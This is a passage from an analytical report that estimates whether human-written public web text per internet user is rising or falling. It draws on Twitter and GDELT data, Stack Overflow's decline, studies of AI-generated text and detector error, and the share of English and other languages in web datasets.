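GDELT used a random sample of 1 percent of all tweets. For each day, it divided the number of tweets by the number of accounts that tweeted that day. This ratio leaves out accounts that did not tweet, so if half of Twitter's users stopped posting and the rest carried on as before, it would not change, even though tweets per user would have halved.

The small sample causes a second problem, because GDELT would have found a nearly flat line almost regardless of how much ordinary users tweeted. If every active account sends five tweets a day, a 1 percent sample includes an average of 0.05 tweets per account and has a 4.9 percent chance of including at least one tweet from any given account. The sample therefore shows 0.05 ÷ 0.049, or 1.02, tweets for each account that appears in it. If every account doubles its output to ten tweets, that ratio rises only to 1.05. Only accounts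 that post hundreds of times a day, such as bots and newsrooms, change the ratio much.

GDELT's record of the amount of text is more useful because it leaves out retweets, usernames and links, so it comes close to measuring what people wrote themselves. Leetaru (2019) gives the earlier figures in *Twitter users mostly retweet politicians and celebrities. That's a big change*.

| Period | Tweets per day | Original text per day |
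|---|---|---|
| January 2012 | 260 million | just over 11 GB |
| 2013 | 500 million at the peak | 20.5 GB |
| Late 2018 | 320 million | 10.5 GB |
| Spring 2020 | nearly 500 million | 15 GB |

GDELT says Twitter's user base had stopped growing in the later years. If it was about the same size in 2013 and 2018, original text per user fell by nearly half, or about 12 log points a year. Tweet counts show only part of this fall because they include retweets, which rose from 20 percent of all tweets in 2012 to more than 50 percent. But the direction of the change depends on the starting year, since the site's users wrote about a third more text in spring 2020 than in January 2012.

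Changes to the site's design also affect the counts. In October 2020 Twitter began asking people to add a comment before retweeting. The number of tweets fell by 100 million a day, or about a fifth, according to the GDELT Project's *Visualizing Twitter's Evolution Jan 2012*, which extends the series to January 2021. The change did not affect the amount of original text.

Even perfect data from Twitter would not be enough to tell whether each internet user writes more or less than before. At 4 bytes a token, Twitter's 15 gigabytes a day is about 1.4 trillion tokens a year, less than 1 percent of the 180 to 500 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues estimate for the whole internet. As with Reddit, people may also move their writing from one site to another.

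### Fewer people post

Fewer people in the United Kingdom seem to post publicly than before. *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), by the communications regulator Ofcom, reports a survey of 7,533 adults in autumn 2025. Among adults who use social media, 49 percent actively posted, shared or commented, down from 61 percent in 2024. Ofcom calls the trend only indicative because it changed its survey method between the two years. A 12-point fall in one year is large enough that the new method probably explains part of it.

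Ofcom also interviews about 20 people in depth every year. Some of them had stopped posting, and others now preferred posts that soon disappear, such as Instagram Stories. These posts add to what a user writes, but they rarely last long enough for a crawler to copy them. In the main survey, 49 percent of adults worried that their posts could cause them problems later, up from 43 percent a year earlier.

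The share of people who post can fall without reducing the amount of text much, because a small minority writes most of it. Suppose each of the 12 people in every 100 who stopped posting had written a tenth as much as each of the 49 who continued. If each of the 49 writes one unit of text, the group's total output falls from 50.2 units to 49, or by 2.4 percent. The survey would have to measure how much people write, not just whether they post, to show a change in output.

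There is even less evidence that people have switched from text to video. Some men in Ofcom's interviews now watch little besides YouTube, but that replaces television, not writing. On Twitter, the share of tweets with a link, including attached pictures and videos, rose from about 13 percent in 2012 to around 40 percent in early 2019, according to Leetaru. GDELT found that the share had peaked in mid-2017.

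Switching from writing to video can reduce or increase the amount of text on the web. Someone who films a recipe instead of writing it down may publish only a ten-word caption. But at a normal speaking pace of 150 words a minute, a ten-minute video contains 1,500 words, more than most written recipes. If the site publishes a transcript, the switch to video adds text.

### Stack Overflow

The steepest known fall in public writing was at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Its users asked 207,204 questions in March 2014, the busiest month, and 1,442 in July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July*. That is a fall of more than 99 percent. The decline began around 2014, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead*, so ChatGPT, released in November 2022, cannot have started it.

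Researchers disagree about how much ChatGPT added to the fall in activity on Stack Overflow. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) lists the main estimates. One team compared Stack Overflow with other websites and attributed a 25 percent fall in activity to ChatGPT. Another made comparisons within the site and put the average fall at 14 percent, although an earlier version of its study had given 2.6 percent. Ibrahim and Zaki object that neither team compared the site over the same months with communities that a chatbot cannot easily replace. If activity trends in different communities were already diverging, that divergence could look like an effect of ChatGPT.

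Ibrahim and Zaki compared posting in 26 Reddit communities where people ask for practical advice, such as legal or medical advice, with posting in 90 hobby communities on subjects such as knitting and houseplants. They looked at how posting changed between December 2021 to May 2022 and the same months a year later. Posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1 percent relative to the hobby communities, and the margin of error rules out a fall of more than 3.4 percent. They repeated the calculation for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found apparent effects as large as the published ones. Posts in communities for idle curiosity, for example, fell by 18 percent after ChatGPT's release, but they had already been falling by about 18 percent a year.

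Posts by chatbots could have hidden a fall in human posting, so the two researchers ran an AI-text detector over 274,411 posts. The AI-written share rose by 2 to 3 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby communities. Hiding even the smallest decline reported for Reddit would have required a difference of 5.1 points. However, the comparison would not detect a fall in human posting that occurred in both kinds of community.

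Drift casts doubt on the early estimates for Stack Overflow but cannot explain the later collapse. If the number of questions had fallen by 18 percent a year from the peak in 2014, there would have been about 18,000 questions in July 2026, more than 12 times the actual number.

The kinds of questions that disappeared also suggest that people began asking chatbots instead. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 54,600 questions from 2020 to 2025 by difficulty. The share of basic questions fell from 33 percent before ChatGPT to 7 percent three years after its release, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 percent. Basic and intermediate questions declined mainly on popular subjects, where models had plenty of training text. The study found no similar shift in subjects between 2019 and 2022.

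People almost certainly asked fewer advanced questions, even though the share of such questions grew 3.6-fold. Their number fell if the total dropped by more than 72 percent, and by 2025 the monthly total was back at the level of the site's earliest days. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) summarises research finding that the remaining questions are longer and that newer users account for most of the decline. The extra length offsets only a tiny part of the drop in questions.

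*What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) reports an almost equally steep fall on a smaller sister site about the Ethereum blockchain, where questions dropped from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025. The study found no shift there towards the subjects that users had always found hardest to answer. Interest in Ethereum programming may also have declined in those years, but the study has no outside measure of it.

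The loss is tiny for the web as a whole. If each question and its answers came to 1,000 tokens, Stack Overflow produced about 2.5 billion tokens a year at its peak rate, or 0.005 percent of a yearly flow of 50 trillion. The programmers may not be writing less, since many presumably type the same questions into a chatbot. In the four-factor equation, that lowers the public share, not output per user.

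### Evidence that people write more

Time spent online is a poor guide to how much people write. McMahon, in *Fewer UK adults posting on social media, Ofcom finds*, reports that British adults spent an average of 4 hours 30 minutes a day online in 2025. The average internet user writes roughly 110 words a day, by a rough estimate, which would take less than three minutes to type at 40 words a minute, or about 1 percent of that time. Someone could therefore spend an extra half hour online every day without writing more, or write twice as much with little change in their screen time.

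Web pages have become longer, though recent data from Visokay and colleagues suggest slower growth than the earlier estimate of 2 to 4 percent a year. Among pages with at least 500 characters of text, the share with 300 words or more rose from 49.1 percent in January 2019 to 54.3 percent in August 2026, while the share with fewer than 150 words fell from 24.3 to 20.6 percent. If the average lengths within the short, medium and long groups stayed at about 100, 225 and 800 words, the overall average rose by 7 percent, or about 1 percent a year. The 800 is a guess, but 1,500 would give nearly the same rate. Longer pages mean more output per user only if people don't publish fewer of them. Language models also tend to write at length, so they may have written some of the extra words.

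AI can also bring people to sites where they write. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a study of the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. The study found that the summaries increased comments by 12 percent in the Reddit communities that Google indexes, with no detectable change in posts.

The clearest rise is at arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before or alongside publication in a journal. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026, according to arXiv's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026). They grew about 40 percent a year, far faster than the number of scientists can have grown. Its moderators were seeing more thin papers on narrow subjects, and in October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap response to AI.

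Scientists are unusual because their careers depend on how much they publish and a chatbot saves them much of the work of drafting. A doubling of papers therefore doesn't show whether the average internet user writes more. It also doesn't show how much of the text people wrote themselves. Some of the extra papers may come from researchers who used a chatbot to help write up old results, and others may have been written almost entirely by a chatbot.

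### How much new text comes from AI

Several studies have estimated how many new pages AI models write. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) studied new English-language websites in the Internet Archive, which has saved copies of web pages since the 1990s. Details of their sample below come from The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. In *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, the marketing agency Graphite looked only at articles. The table compares these two studies with those by Visokay and colleagues and by Bestvater and colleagues at Pew Research Center.

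| Study | Sample | Counted as AI | Detector and false positives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages, 2019–2026 | Generated or revised by a model | Open Pangram and Binoculars; Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English and 28.5% of bilingual pages from before 2022 | 24% of all pages in August 2026, after correction |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 10,000 English pages, July 2026 | Significant signs of AI writing or editing | Open Pangram; about 1% | 10% of all pages, 35% of dated pages from after ChatGPT's release |
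| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites in 33 monthly samples, August 2022 – May 2025 | Fully or partly AI-generated | Pangram v3; share near zero before ChatGPT | 35% of new websites by mid-2025 |
| Graphite | 55,400 English articles, January 2020 – March 2026 | Mainly AI-generated | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero; 1.4% to 1.8% | 50% of new articles in early 2026 |

Each result for new text has its own bias. Only 10 to 15 percent of the pages in Pew's samples carry a publication date, and these are not a random selection. Graphite's sample includes only articles, so it leaves out forums and shop pages. Graphite's detectors missed at most 2 percent of AI-written test articles on average, but those articles were all unedited text from three models.

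Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, reported in 2025 that 74 percent of the 900,000 new pages it studied contained AI content, a much higher figure than Graphite's. Ahrefs counted pages with any AI content, whereas Graphite counted articles that were mainly AI-generated. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a paper on websites dominated by machine text, cites the Ahrefs study.

The studies also disagree about the trend. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles reached 36 percent within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48 percent within two, and has stayed near 50 percent since early 2025. If models kept writing half of all new pages, the AI share of the whole web would rise more slowly as it approached half. Visokay and colleagues instead found that the share rose faster over time, by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. Both findings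 can be right if AI is still spreading through pages that aren't English articles, or if more people now use it for light editing.

None of these shares shows whether people write less than before. If models write half of all new articles, the total may have doubled while people write as many as before, or it may be unchanged while people write half as many. Distinguishing between these cases requires the number of new articles in each year, which none of the four studies gives.

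### Why detector errors affect the trend

A detector's false positive rate is the share of human-written pages that it wrongly flags as AI. Its sensitivity is the share of AI pages that it correctly flags. Together they determine what a survey of the web reports:

flagged share = sensitivity × AI share + false positive rate × (1 − AI share)

Visokay and colleagues measured a sensitivity of about 72 percent and a false positive rate of about 4.5 percent for Open Pangram on English text. A detector with exactly those rates would flag 4.5 percent of pages when there is no AI text and 20.7 percent when the true share is 24 percent. A true rise of 24 points would therefore show up as a rise of about 16 points.

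Researchers can correct for errors that stay constant. Visokay and colleagues estimate the false positive rate from pages that Common Crawl collected before 2022, when the web had hardly any AI text. They need separate rates for different kinds of pages because Open Pangram flagged six times as many old bilingual pages as old English ones. Without that correction, a web with more bilingual pages would appear to contain more AI text even if nobody used a model.

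Errors that change over time are harder to remove. If people start using chatbot phrases in their own writing, a detector may flag more human pages each year. A rise in the false positive rate from 2 to 6 percent would make human output appear to fall by 4 percent. If text from newer models is harder to recognise, the detector will count more AI pages as human, and human output will appear to grow. Detection is already weak in languages other than English, where Open Pangram caught only 36 percent of AI text in tests.

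Counting typical AI words cannot replace a detector, because models' word use changes. Bestvater and colleagues tracked 27 such words, including "delve" and "tapestry", on pages published after ChatGPT's release. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the words' frequency fell from 28 to 26 per 10,000 words, while the share of .com pages that their detector flagged rose from 6.6 to 9.4 percent.

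Switching AI detectors can shift the results by as much as a year's growth. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that Graphite's first study relied on one detector, Surfer, with a false positive rate of 4.2 percent. When Graphite repeated the work with three detectors, its estimates were 3.3 percentage points lower on average. Joining the old series to the new one would therefore show a false drop caused by the change in detectors.

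### Written, edited or generated

Text is human-written if a person chose the words without using an AI model. It is AI-edited if a person wrote a draft and a model revised it, and AI-generated if a model composed it from instructions, even if a person checked the result. Documents often fall in between, for example when someone asks a model for an outline, writes half the paragraphs and lets the model finish the rest.

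AI detectors differ in how they classify documents that people write together with language models. Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on 258 such English essays and scientific texts. In the typical text, the model had produced 77 percent of the tokens. Open Pangram flagged 94 percent of the texts and Binoculars only 34 percent, although the two performed about equally well on fully AI-generated English text. A researcher who uses Binoculars would therefore count most of the co-written texts as human work.

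Nobody knows how many articles mix human and AI writing. In Graphite's sample, GPTZero labelled 6 percent of articles as mixed, and Pangram found AI-assisted text in 2 percent. Ahrefs' finding that 74 percent of pages contain some AI text suggests that mixed pages are far more common, since Graphite found only half of articles to be mainly AI-written.

Many people who wrote before ChatGPT now write with AI help. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) followed 9,573 people who had posted at least three answers on the Stack Exchange network, which includes Stack Overflow, in the year before ChatGPT's release and at least three in the year after. Typical AI wording rose more among those who wrote on programming-heavy sites, where a chatbot was most useful, than among those who wrote on other sites. This difference was about 60 percent as large as the difference for the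 sites as a whole, and was statistically significant on only one measure. So part of the rise came from established authors changing how they write, not only from new accounts pasting in answers.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how the trend can change direction depending on which text counts as written by users. In 2022, a group of users writes 100 units of text without AI. In 2026, a group of the same size publishes 85 units that they wrote alone, 25 that they wrote and a model edited, and 40 that a model generated for them.

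| What counts as the users' output | 2022 | 2026 | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written only | 100 | 85 | −4% |
| Human-written and AI-edited | 100 | 110 | +2% |
| Everything they publish | 100 | 150 | +11% |

The invented AI shares are realistic. AI-edited and AI-generated text together make up 43 percent of the 2026 total, which is between the estimates of 35 percent from Dolezal and colleagues and 50 percent from Graphite.

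Whether scientists write more or less for arXiv than before also depends on where one draws the line between their writing and a model's. Monthly submissions doubled from about 20,000 to 40,000 in the two years to September 2026. If models only polished the English, scientists' output doubled too. But if models composed more than half of that September's papers, scientists composed fewer themselves than two years earlier, when they presumably still did most of the writing.

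For training data, it makes sense to count AI-edited text as human output, because the facts and arguments still come from a person. It makes less sense to count AI-generated text, which mostly rearranges what the model learned from earlier text. Current detectors can't reliably tell the two apart, so any estimate that makes this distinction is rough.

### A range for human output per user

Nearly all the evidence concerns public text, so the estimate here is of public text per internet user, counting only text that people write or have a model edit. It starts from the long-run growth of 5 log points a year between 2000 and 2024 and subtracts the writing that models have taken over from people.

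Suppose models generated 35 of every 100 units of new text in mid-2026, up from almost none at the end of 2022, and people wrote the other 65. If a third of the AI-generated text replaced text that people would otherwise have written, they would have written about 77 units without AI. A fall from 77 to 65 over three and a half years is nearly 5 log points a year, which cancels out the long-run growth.

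| Share of AI-generated text that replaced human text | Yearly change in human output per user |
|---|---|
| None | +5% |
| A third | about 0% |
| Two thirds | −4% |
| All | −7% |

The true share could be anywhere in this table. Visokay and colleagues found that the least connected sites, which belong mostly to small businesses, local organisations and individuals, account for nearly four fifths of the increase in AI text. A dog-walking service that asks a chatbot for a page about its prices might otherwise have written the page by hand or left it out. Spam sites with thousands of generated pages replace hardly any human writing. The result also depends on the assumed 35 percent. At Graphite's 50 percent, human output per user would fall by about 3 percent a year even if only a third of the AI text replaced human writing.

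A range of −5 to +5 percent a year seems defensible for the change in how much each user writes, with no change as the central guess. AI pages are unlikely to fully replace human-written ones, because so many of them are pages that nobody would have written by hand. Growth above 5 percent is hard to reconcile with the lower rate of posting in Britain, the loss of original text on Twitter after 2013 and the slow increase in page length. Reddit is close to the middle of the range, since its posts grew slightly more slowly than the number of internet users in 2025.

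The evidence for this range is very weak. The long-run growth could have been anything from −5 to +14 log points a year, the replaced share is a guess, and the surveys and platform counts cover a few countries and sites. No study has measured how much text the same people put online across all the sites they use over several years. Villalobos and colleagues assume constant output, which lies in the middle of the range, but this evidence can't confirm it.

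Premise 4 nevertheless probably holds for human text, because even 5 percent annual growth in how much each user writes is less than half of the nearly 12 log points a year needed to make up for slower growth in users. The premise may well fail for human and AI-generated text combined. If a third of the AI-generated text replaced human writing, total text per user has grown by nearly 13 log points a year since the end of 2022, which is enough. That growth depends on a rising AI share, and the AI share of English articles stopped rising in early 2025.

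## New text in languages other than English

Most people who came online recently, and most who are still offline, do not speak English as a first language. Many of their languages have very little text online. Hindi has some 600 million speakers, but W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts its share of websites at no more than 0.1 percent in every year since 2015. If speakers of such languages started publishing as much as English speakers do, their writing could replace some of the growth the web loses as adoption slows. The size of this effect depends on how much text these languages have now, and estimates differ widely.

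### How much of the web is in English

Villalobos and colleagues cite three figures for the English share: about 45 percent of pages in Common Crawl, 58.8 percent from a 2023 DataReportal publication, and about 20 percent from the Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity in the Internet (OBDILCI). The 58.8 percent probably comes from W3Techs, a company that surveys the technology behind websites, since W3Techs reported a similar figure, 57.7 percent, for January 2023.

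W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) lists 49.5 percent of websites as English in August 2026, and W3Techs seems to assign each site a single language. Two other counts of websites are almost the same. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 50.5 percent of the million sites most visited by Chrome users were in English. An undated post by a web data company, *What languages does the web speak?*, gives 51 percent.

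OBDILCI counts every language version of a site. Its *1st MECILDI runs 4/2026* (2026) reports that a new detection program found English in 22 percent of the language versions of sites on Tranco, a list of the million most visited sites. Those sites average three language versions each, according to OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), so a hundred sites would have about 300 versions, about 66 of them in English. About two thirds of the sites would therefore have an English version, which is compatible with W3Techs' finding that English is the main language of half of them.

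Counts of pages fall in between. Common Crawl detects up to three languages on a page and publishes statistics on the main one. Visokay and colleagues instead grouped the pages by whether they contained English, another language or both. In August 2026, 35.9 percent of pages with enough text to analyse were only in English, 37.3 percent had no English and 25.0 percent combined English with another language. The English share is 36 or 61 percent, depending on whether mixed pages count as English. Some mixed pages may be Thai or Turkish pages with English menus. In *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026), volunteers labelled lines of web text by language and gave the button text "Post a Comment" five different labels.

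| Source | What it counts | English share |
|---|---|---|
| W3Techs | Websites, August 2026 | 49.5% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Chrome's million most visited sites, 2025 | 50.5% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Common Crawl pages only in English, August 2026 | 35.9% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Common Crawl pages with any English, August 2026 | 61% |
| OBDILCI | Language versions of the million most visited sites, April 2026 | 22% |
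| OBDILCI | Estimate for the whole web | 20–27% |

OBDILCI objects that popular sites use more English than the rest of the web. W3Techs' *Usage of English as content language broken down by ranking* (2026) supports this only in part. English is used by 59.8 percent of the top thousand sites, 47.8 percent of the top million, and 49.7 percent of all the sites in the survey, so it is slightly more common outside the top million than inside it. OBDILCI's estimate for the whole web also looks low by its own method, which divides W3Techs' figure by the average number of language versions per site. OBDILCI puts that average at 1.6 for the whole web, and dividing 50 percent by 1.6 gives 31 percent.

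Estimates differ far more for Chinese. W3Techs finds it on 1.1 percent of sites and the web data company finds it on about 10 percent, while OBDILCI uses a model based on indirect indicators to estimate that it makes up 19 percent of web content. OBDILCI also did its own count using the Tranco list and found less than 3 percent, which it attributes to the list leaving out the sites people in China visit.

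OBDILCI's *English@Web* defends the higher figures for Chinese and Hindi with the rule of thumb that a language's share of content is rarely less than half or more than twice its share of internet users. English speakers fell from 27.3 percent of users in 2011 to 15.8 percent in 2024. To keep the English share of content constant, they would have had to produce 73 percent more per person relative to everyone else, which OBDILCI finds implausible. But that relative increase could occur without any English speaker writing more. If newcomers write about 30 percent as much as earlier users, as the evidence on late adopters suggests, a large rise in the number of users who speak other languages brings a much smaller rise in text in those languages.

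### A change in share is not growth

W3Techs put English at 55.6 percent of websites in 2015, 51.2 percent in 2018, 63.6 percent in 2022 and 49.4 percent in January 2026. These swings can't all reflect real changes in the web. German, for example, fell from 6.0 percent in 2019 to 2.0 percent in 2022 and was back at 5.9 percent in 2026, which is surely too large a swing to have come from sites being deleted and rebuilt. According to OBDILCI, W3Techs drew its sites from a list of 10 million until 2022 and then switched to Tranco. The change of list may therefore explain part of English's six-point fall since 2015.

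The Common Crawl series is steadier. Between January 2019 and August 2026, the share of pages written only in English fell from 39.0 to 35.9 percent, and the share with no English rose from 35.8 to 37.3 percent.

These shares show how fast English grew relative to the total, but not how fast either grew:

growth of all pages − growth of English pages = ln(39.0 ÷ 35.9) ÷ 7.6 years = 1.1 log points a year

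All pages together grew by 4.1 points a year if pages only in English grew by 3, and shrank by 1.9 if those pages shrank by 3. Common Crawl's data can't show which is right, because the number of pages in each crawl depends on how many Common Crawl chooses to fetch.

The shift away from English-only pages is larger for text that people wrote without AI. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026 language models had generated or edited text on 32.8 percent of English-only pages, 20.2 percent of mixed pages and 17.0 percent of pages without English. With those pages removed, English-only pages make up about 32 percent of the remainder, down from 39 percent in 2019, when there was hardly any AI text. By this measure, the total number of pages grew 2.8 log points a year faster than the number of English-only pages. Most of that gap arises because a larger share of English-only pages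 was removed for containing AI text. AI-free pages without any English also fell from about 36 to 31 of every 100 pages in the crawl.

OBDILCI's figures imply a faster shift. It puts English at around 50 percent of the web in 2007 and 22 percent in 2026, which would mean that the web as a whole grew 4.3 log points a year faster than its English part. However, the two figures come from different methods.

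### Multilingual datasets

Developers who want text in many languages usually start from Common Crawl and filter it. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, processed 96 of its crawls from 2013 to 2024. They set aside the roughly 40 percent of documents that a language detector identified as English and built their dataset from the rest. It contains 5 billion documents and 20 terabytes of text in 1,868 combinations of language and script. Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025), in *HPLT 3.0*, combined Common Crawl with older crawls from the Internet Archive and arrived at about 30 trillion tokens in nearly 200 such combinations. They counted several datasets with the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens:

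| Dataset | English tokens | Tokens in other languages | English share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPLT 3.0 | 16 trillion | 13 trillion | 55% |
| FineWeb (English) and FineWeb2 | 17 trillion | 4.9 trillion | 78% |
| HPLT 2.0 | 3.9 trillion | 7.2 trillion | 35% |
| MADLAD-400 | 1.7 trillion | 2.7 trillion | 38% |

Much of the variation comes from how each team removed duplicates. A page that stays online for years turns up in dozens of crawls. For HPLT 3.0, Oepen and colleagues removed near-copies across all crawls in most languages, but only within each crawl for English, Russian and Chinese, to save computing time. An English page could therefore appear many times and a Czech page only once. FineWeb and FineWeb2 differ in the same way. English has 35 percent of the tokens in HPLT 2.0, which removed duplicates only within a crawl or collection in every language. That figure is probably a better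 guide to English's share than the 78 percent.

The amount of text varies enormously from one language to another, even within Europe:

| Language | HPLT 3.0 (billion tokens) | FineWeb2 (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 658 | 329 |
| French | 584 | 292 |
| Czech | 126 | 67 |
| Ukrainian | 81 | 49 |
| Finnish | 73 | 48 |
| Norwegian | 52 | 53 |
| Catalan | 22 | 12 |
| Basque | 3.2 | 1.5 |

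HPLT 3.0 has 13,000 tokens of Finnish for each of the language's roughly 5.5 million speakers, but fewer than 1,200 tokens of Spanish for each of its roughly 560 million. Finland's wealth and early adoption of the internet are likely reasons for the difference. Growth between datasets can't be read as growth in writing. The text in languages other than English rose by 80 percent from HPLT 2.0 to 3.0, largely because the team processed almost five times as much raw data from Common Crawl.

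Filtering removes much of the text, especially in smaller languages. Penedo and colleagues first discard documents whose language the detection software identifies with low confidence. For Swahili, models trained best after the team had discarded almost 65 percent of the documents labelled as Swahili. The team then removes near-copies, and after that documents with too much repetition or too few of the language's common words. For some small languages, over 90 percent of the documents that the software labels as the small language are really in a larger, related one, so the team also looks for words that are common in the small language and rare elsewhere.

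Only 203 of FineWeb2's 1,868 language and script combinations have at least 10,000 documents. In 1,320 of the 1,868, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. Oepen and colleagues found the same dependence on Bible sites, particularly in African languages. Language detectors may be part of the reason, because for many languages religious text is nearly all the material available to train them. A detector trained on scripture may fail to recognise the same language in a football forum.

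### Machine-translated text

A company can use a translation program to add ten languages to its website in an afternoon. This increases the amount of text on the web in those languages without anyone writing anything new.

In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) measured how common machine translation is online. They started with pairs of sentences from Common Crawl that a program had matched as translations. They grouped pairs that shared a sentence, so that the German, Thai and Zulu versions of a sentence formed one group. The groups contained 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages, and about 57 percent of these sentences were in groups with three or more languages. Translations in groups with many languages scored lower on an automatic quality check, which suggests that machines produced most of them.

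The collection contains only sentences for which the program had found a translation, so the 57 percent is not the machine-translated share of the web. More important for growth, such sentences made up a large fraction of all the web text that the researchers could find in smaller languages. Text that sites translated into many languages also tended to be short and of low quality, as one would expect from sites seeking visits from search engines.

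Later checks by hand give lower figures, but they don't measure the same thing. Oepen and colleagues asked speakers of 23 languages to mark unnatural documents, including lists of search keywords and very obvious machine translation. The share marked ranged from 10 to 21 percent for French, 1 to 6 percent for Hindi, and 0 to 5 percent for both Yoruba and English. These samples had already passed the filters, and a fluent machine translation would not look unnatural. Judgements also varied between readers, with one reader of Czech marking 34 percent of documents and another marking 1 percent.

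Translation also affects the low estimates of the English share. If 100 popular sites have 300 language versions, 200 are additional, and most of those are presumably translations. OBDILCI's method therefore gives other languages a large share partly because it counts translated text in full. This is reasonable for measuring what readers can find in their own language, but it overstates how much people write in it.

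### Tokens in different scripts

A tokenizer gives common sequences of letters a token of their own and breaks up rare ones. If its makers built it mainly from English text, it splits other scripts into many small pieces. When OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer in *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), it published the number of tokens that a short greeting takes in 20 languages, including these:

| Language | Older tokenizer | Newer tokenizer |
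|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 |
| Chinese | 34 | 24 |
| Arabic | 53 | 26 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 33 |

With the older tokenizer, the Gujarati greeting takes more than five times as many tokens as the English one, and with the newer one about 1.4 times as many. Switching to the newer tokenizer would reduce the amount of Gujarati text on the web, measured in tokens, by 77 percent. Villalobos and colleagues use the older one. Their choice hardly affects their total, because languages such as Gujarati have so little text, but it could badly distort a comparison between languages.

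Counting bytes doesn't avoid the problem, because UTF-8, the usual way of storing text, uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Hindi letter. The tokenizer that Oepen and colleagues used handles many scripts well, but documents in HPLT 3.0 still average 1,187 tokens in other languages and 901 in English. The way the tokenizer splits words probably explains some of this difference.

### Writing in a second language

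Counts by language also miss newcomers who write in a language other than their own. English had 1.5 billion speakers in OBDILCI's 2024 figures, only about 400 million of them native. A Nigerian journalist whose first language is Hausa will usually publish in English, and so will an Indian programmer who answers a question on a forum.

When people whose first language is Hausa or Hindi write in English, they add as much text to the web as they would in their own language, but it counts as growth in English. Slow growth in Hindi text on the web therefore does not prove that Hindi speakers write little. It is unknown how much of the web's public English comes from second-language writers. A survey in the European Commission's *Embracing linguistic diversity in the digital age* (2025) found that 59 percent of web users in six countries prefer to browse in their language of choice, usually their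 native one, but the language people read in is weak evidence of the language they publish in.

### Text that crawlers miss

Villalobos and colleagues assume that Common Crawl is a representative sample of the pages search engines cover, but suggest that both may favour Western sites and miss growth elsewhere. Common Crawl (2024) acknowledges that its data have always been biased towards English, so it asked volunteers for addresses of sites in other languages. By September 2025, 67 people had helped it add over 4,700 addresses, according to Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025). Each address can lead the crawler to many more pages, but 4,700 is a small number for an archive that collects billions of pages at a time. *M-GATE* (2026), a paper on testing language models in many languages, adds that Common Crawl probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts,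 such as Khmer and Assamese.

The makeup of the archive depends heavily on which sites the crawler visits. Common Crawl (2026) publishes the share of pages under each continent's country domains, such as .in for India. Between 2015 and 2017, Asia's share rose from 0.8 to 5.1 percent and Europe's from 4.7 to 21.5 percent. What people published could not have changed that quickly, so the crawler must have begun to visit different sites.

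Bouchaud and Ramaciotti provide some contrary evidence. They compared a billion tokens from a 2025 crawl with Chrome's million most visited sites and found a similar mix of languages, except that the crawl had too much German. But few people in China use Chrome, so the comparison can't show whether Common Crawl misses Chinese text, where sources disagree most. It also can't show what both the crawl and Chrome's list miss, such as small sites in languages with few readers.

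If a crawler always finds only half of the pages in Bengali, it still measures the growth rate of Bengali text correctly but gives that growth too little weight in the total. From 2019 to 2026, the share of pages on country domains in Asia, Africa and South America rose from 9.1 to 12.5 percent. The number of these pages grew about 4.4 log points a year faster than the total, which raised the total's growth by about 0.5 points a year. If the crawler found only half of these pages throughout, the true effect was about 1 point a year. These figures leave out the many Asian and African sites with .com addresses.

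### How much growth other languages can add

The contribution of a group of languages to total growth is its share of all text multiplied by its own growth rate. A group that has 5 percent of all text and grows by 15 percent a year adds 0.05 × 15, or 0.75 percentage points, to total growth. Slower adoption lowers total growth by about 2 points a year if newcomers write 30 percent as much as existing users. The group would have to grow by 40 percent a year to add that much.

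Even very fast growth in the smallest languages would barely change the total number of pages. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* (2026), an automatically generated tally of Common Crawl's statistics, puts Gujarati at 0.0127 percent of pages. If the number of Gujarati pages grew tenfold in a year, the total would rise by about 0.1 percent.

A fast-growing group contributes more to total growth as its share rises. If the group with 5 percent of text keeps growing by 15 percent a year while all other text grows by 3 percent, its share reaches nearly 14 percent after ten years. It then contributes about 2 percentage points to total annual growth, which has risen from 3.6 to 4.6 percent.

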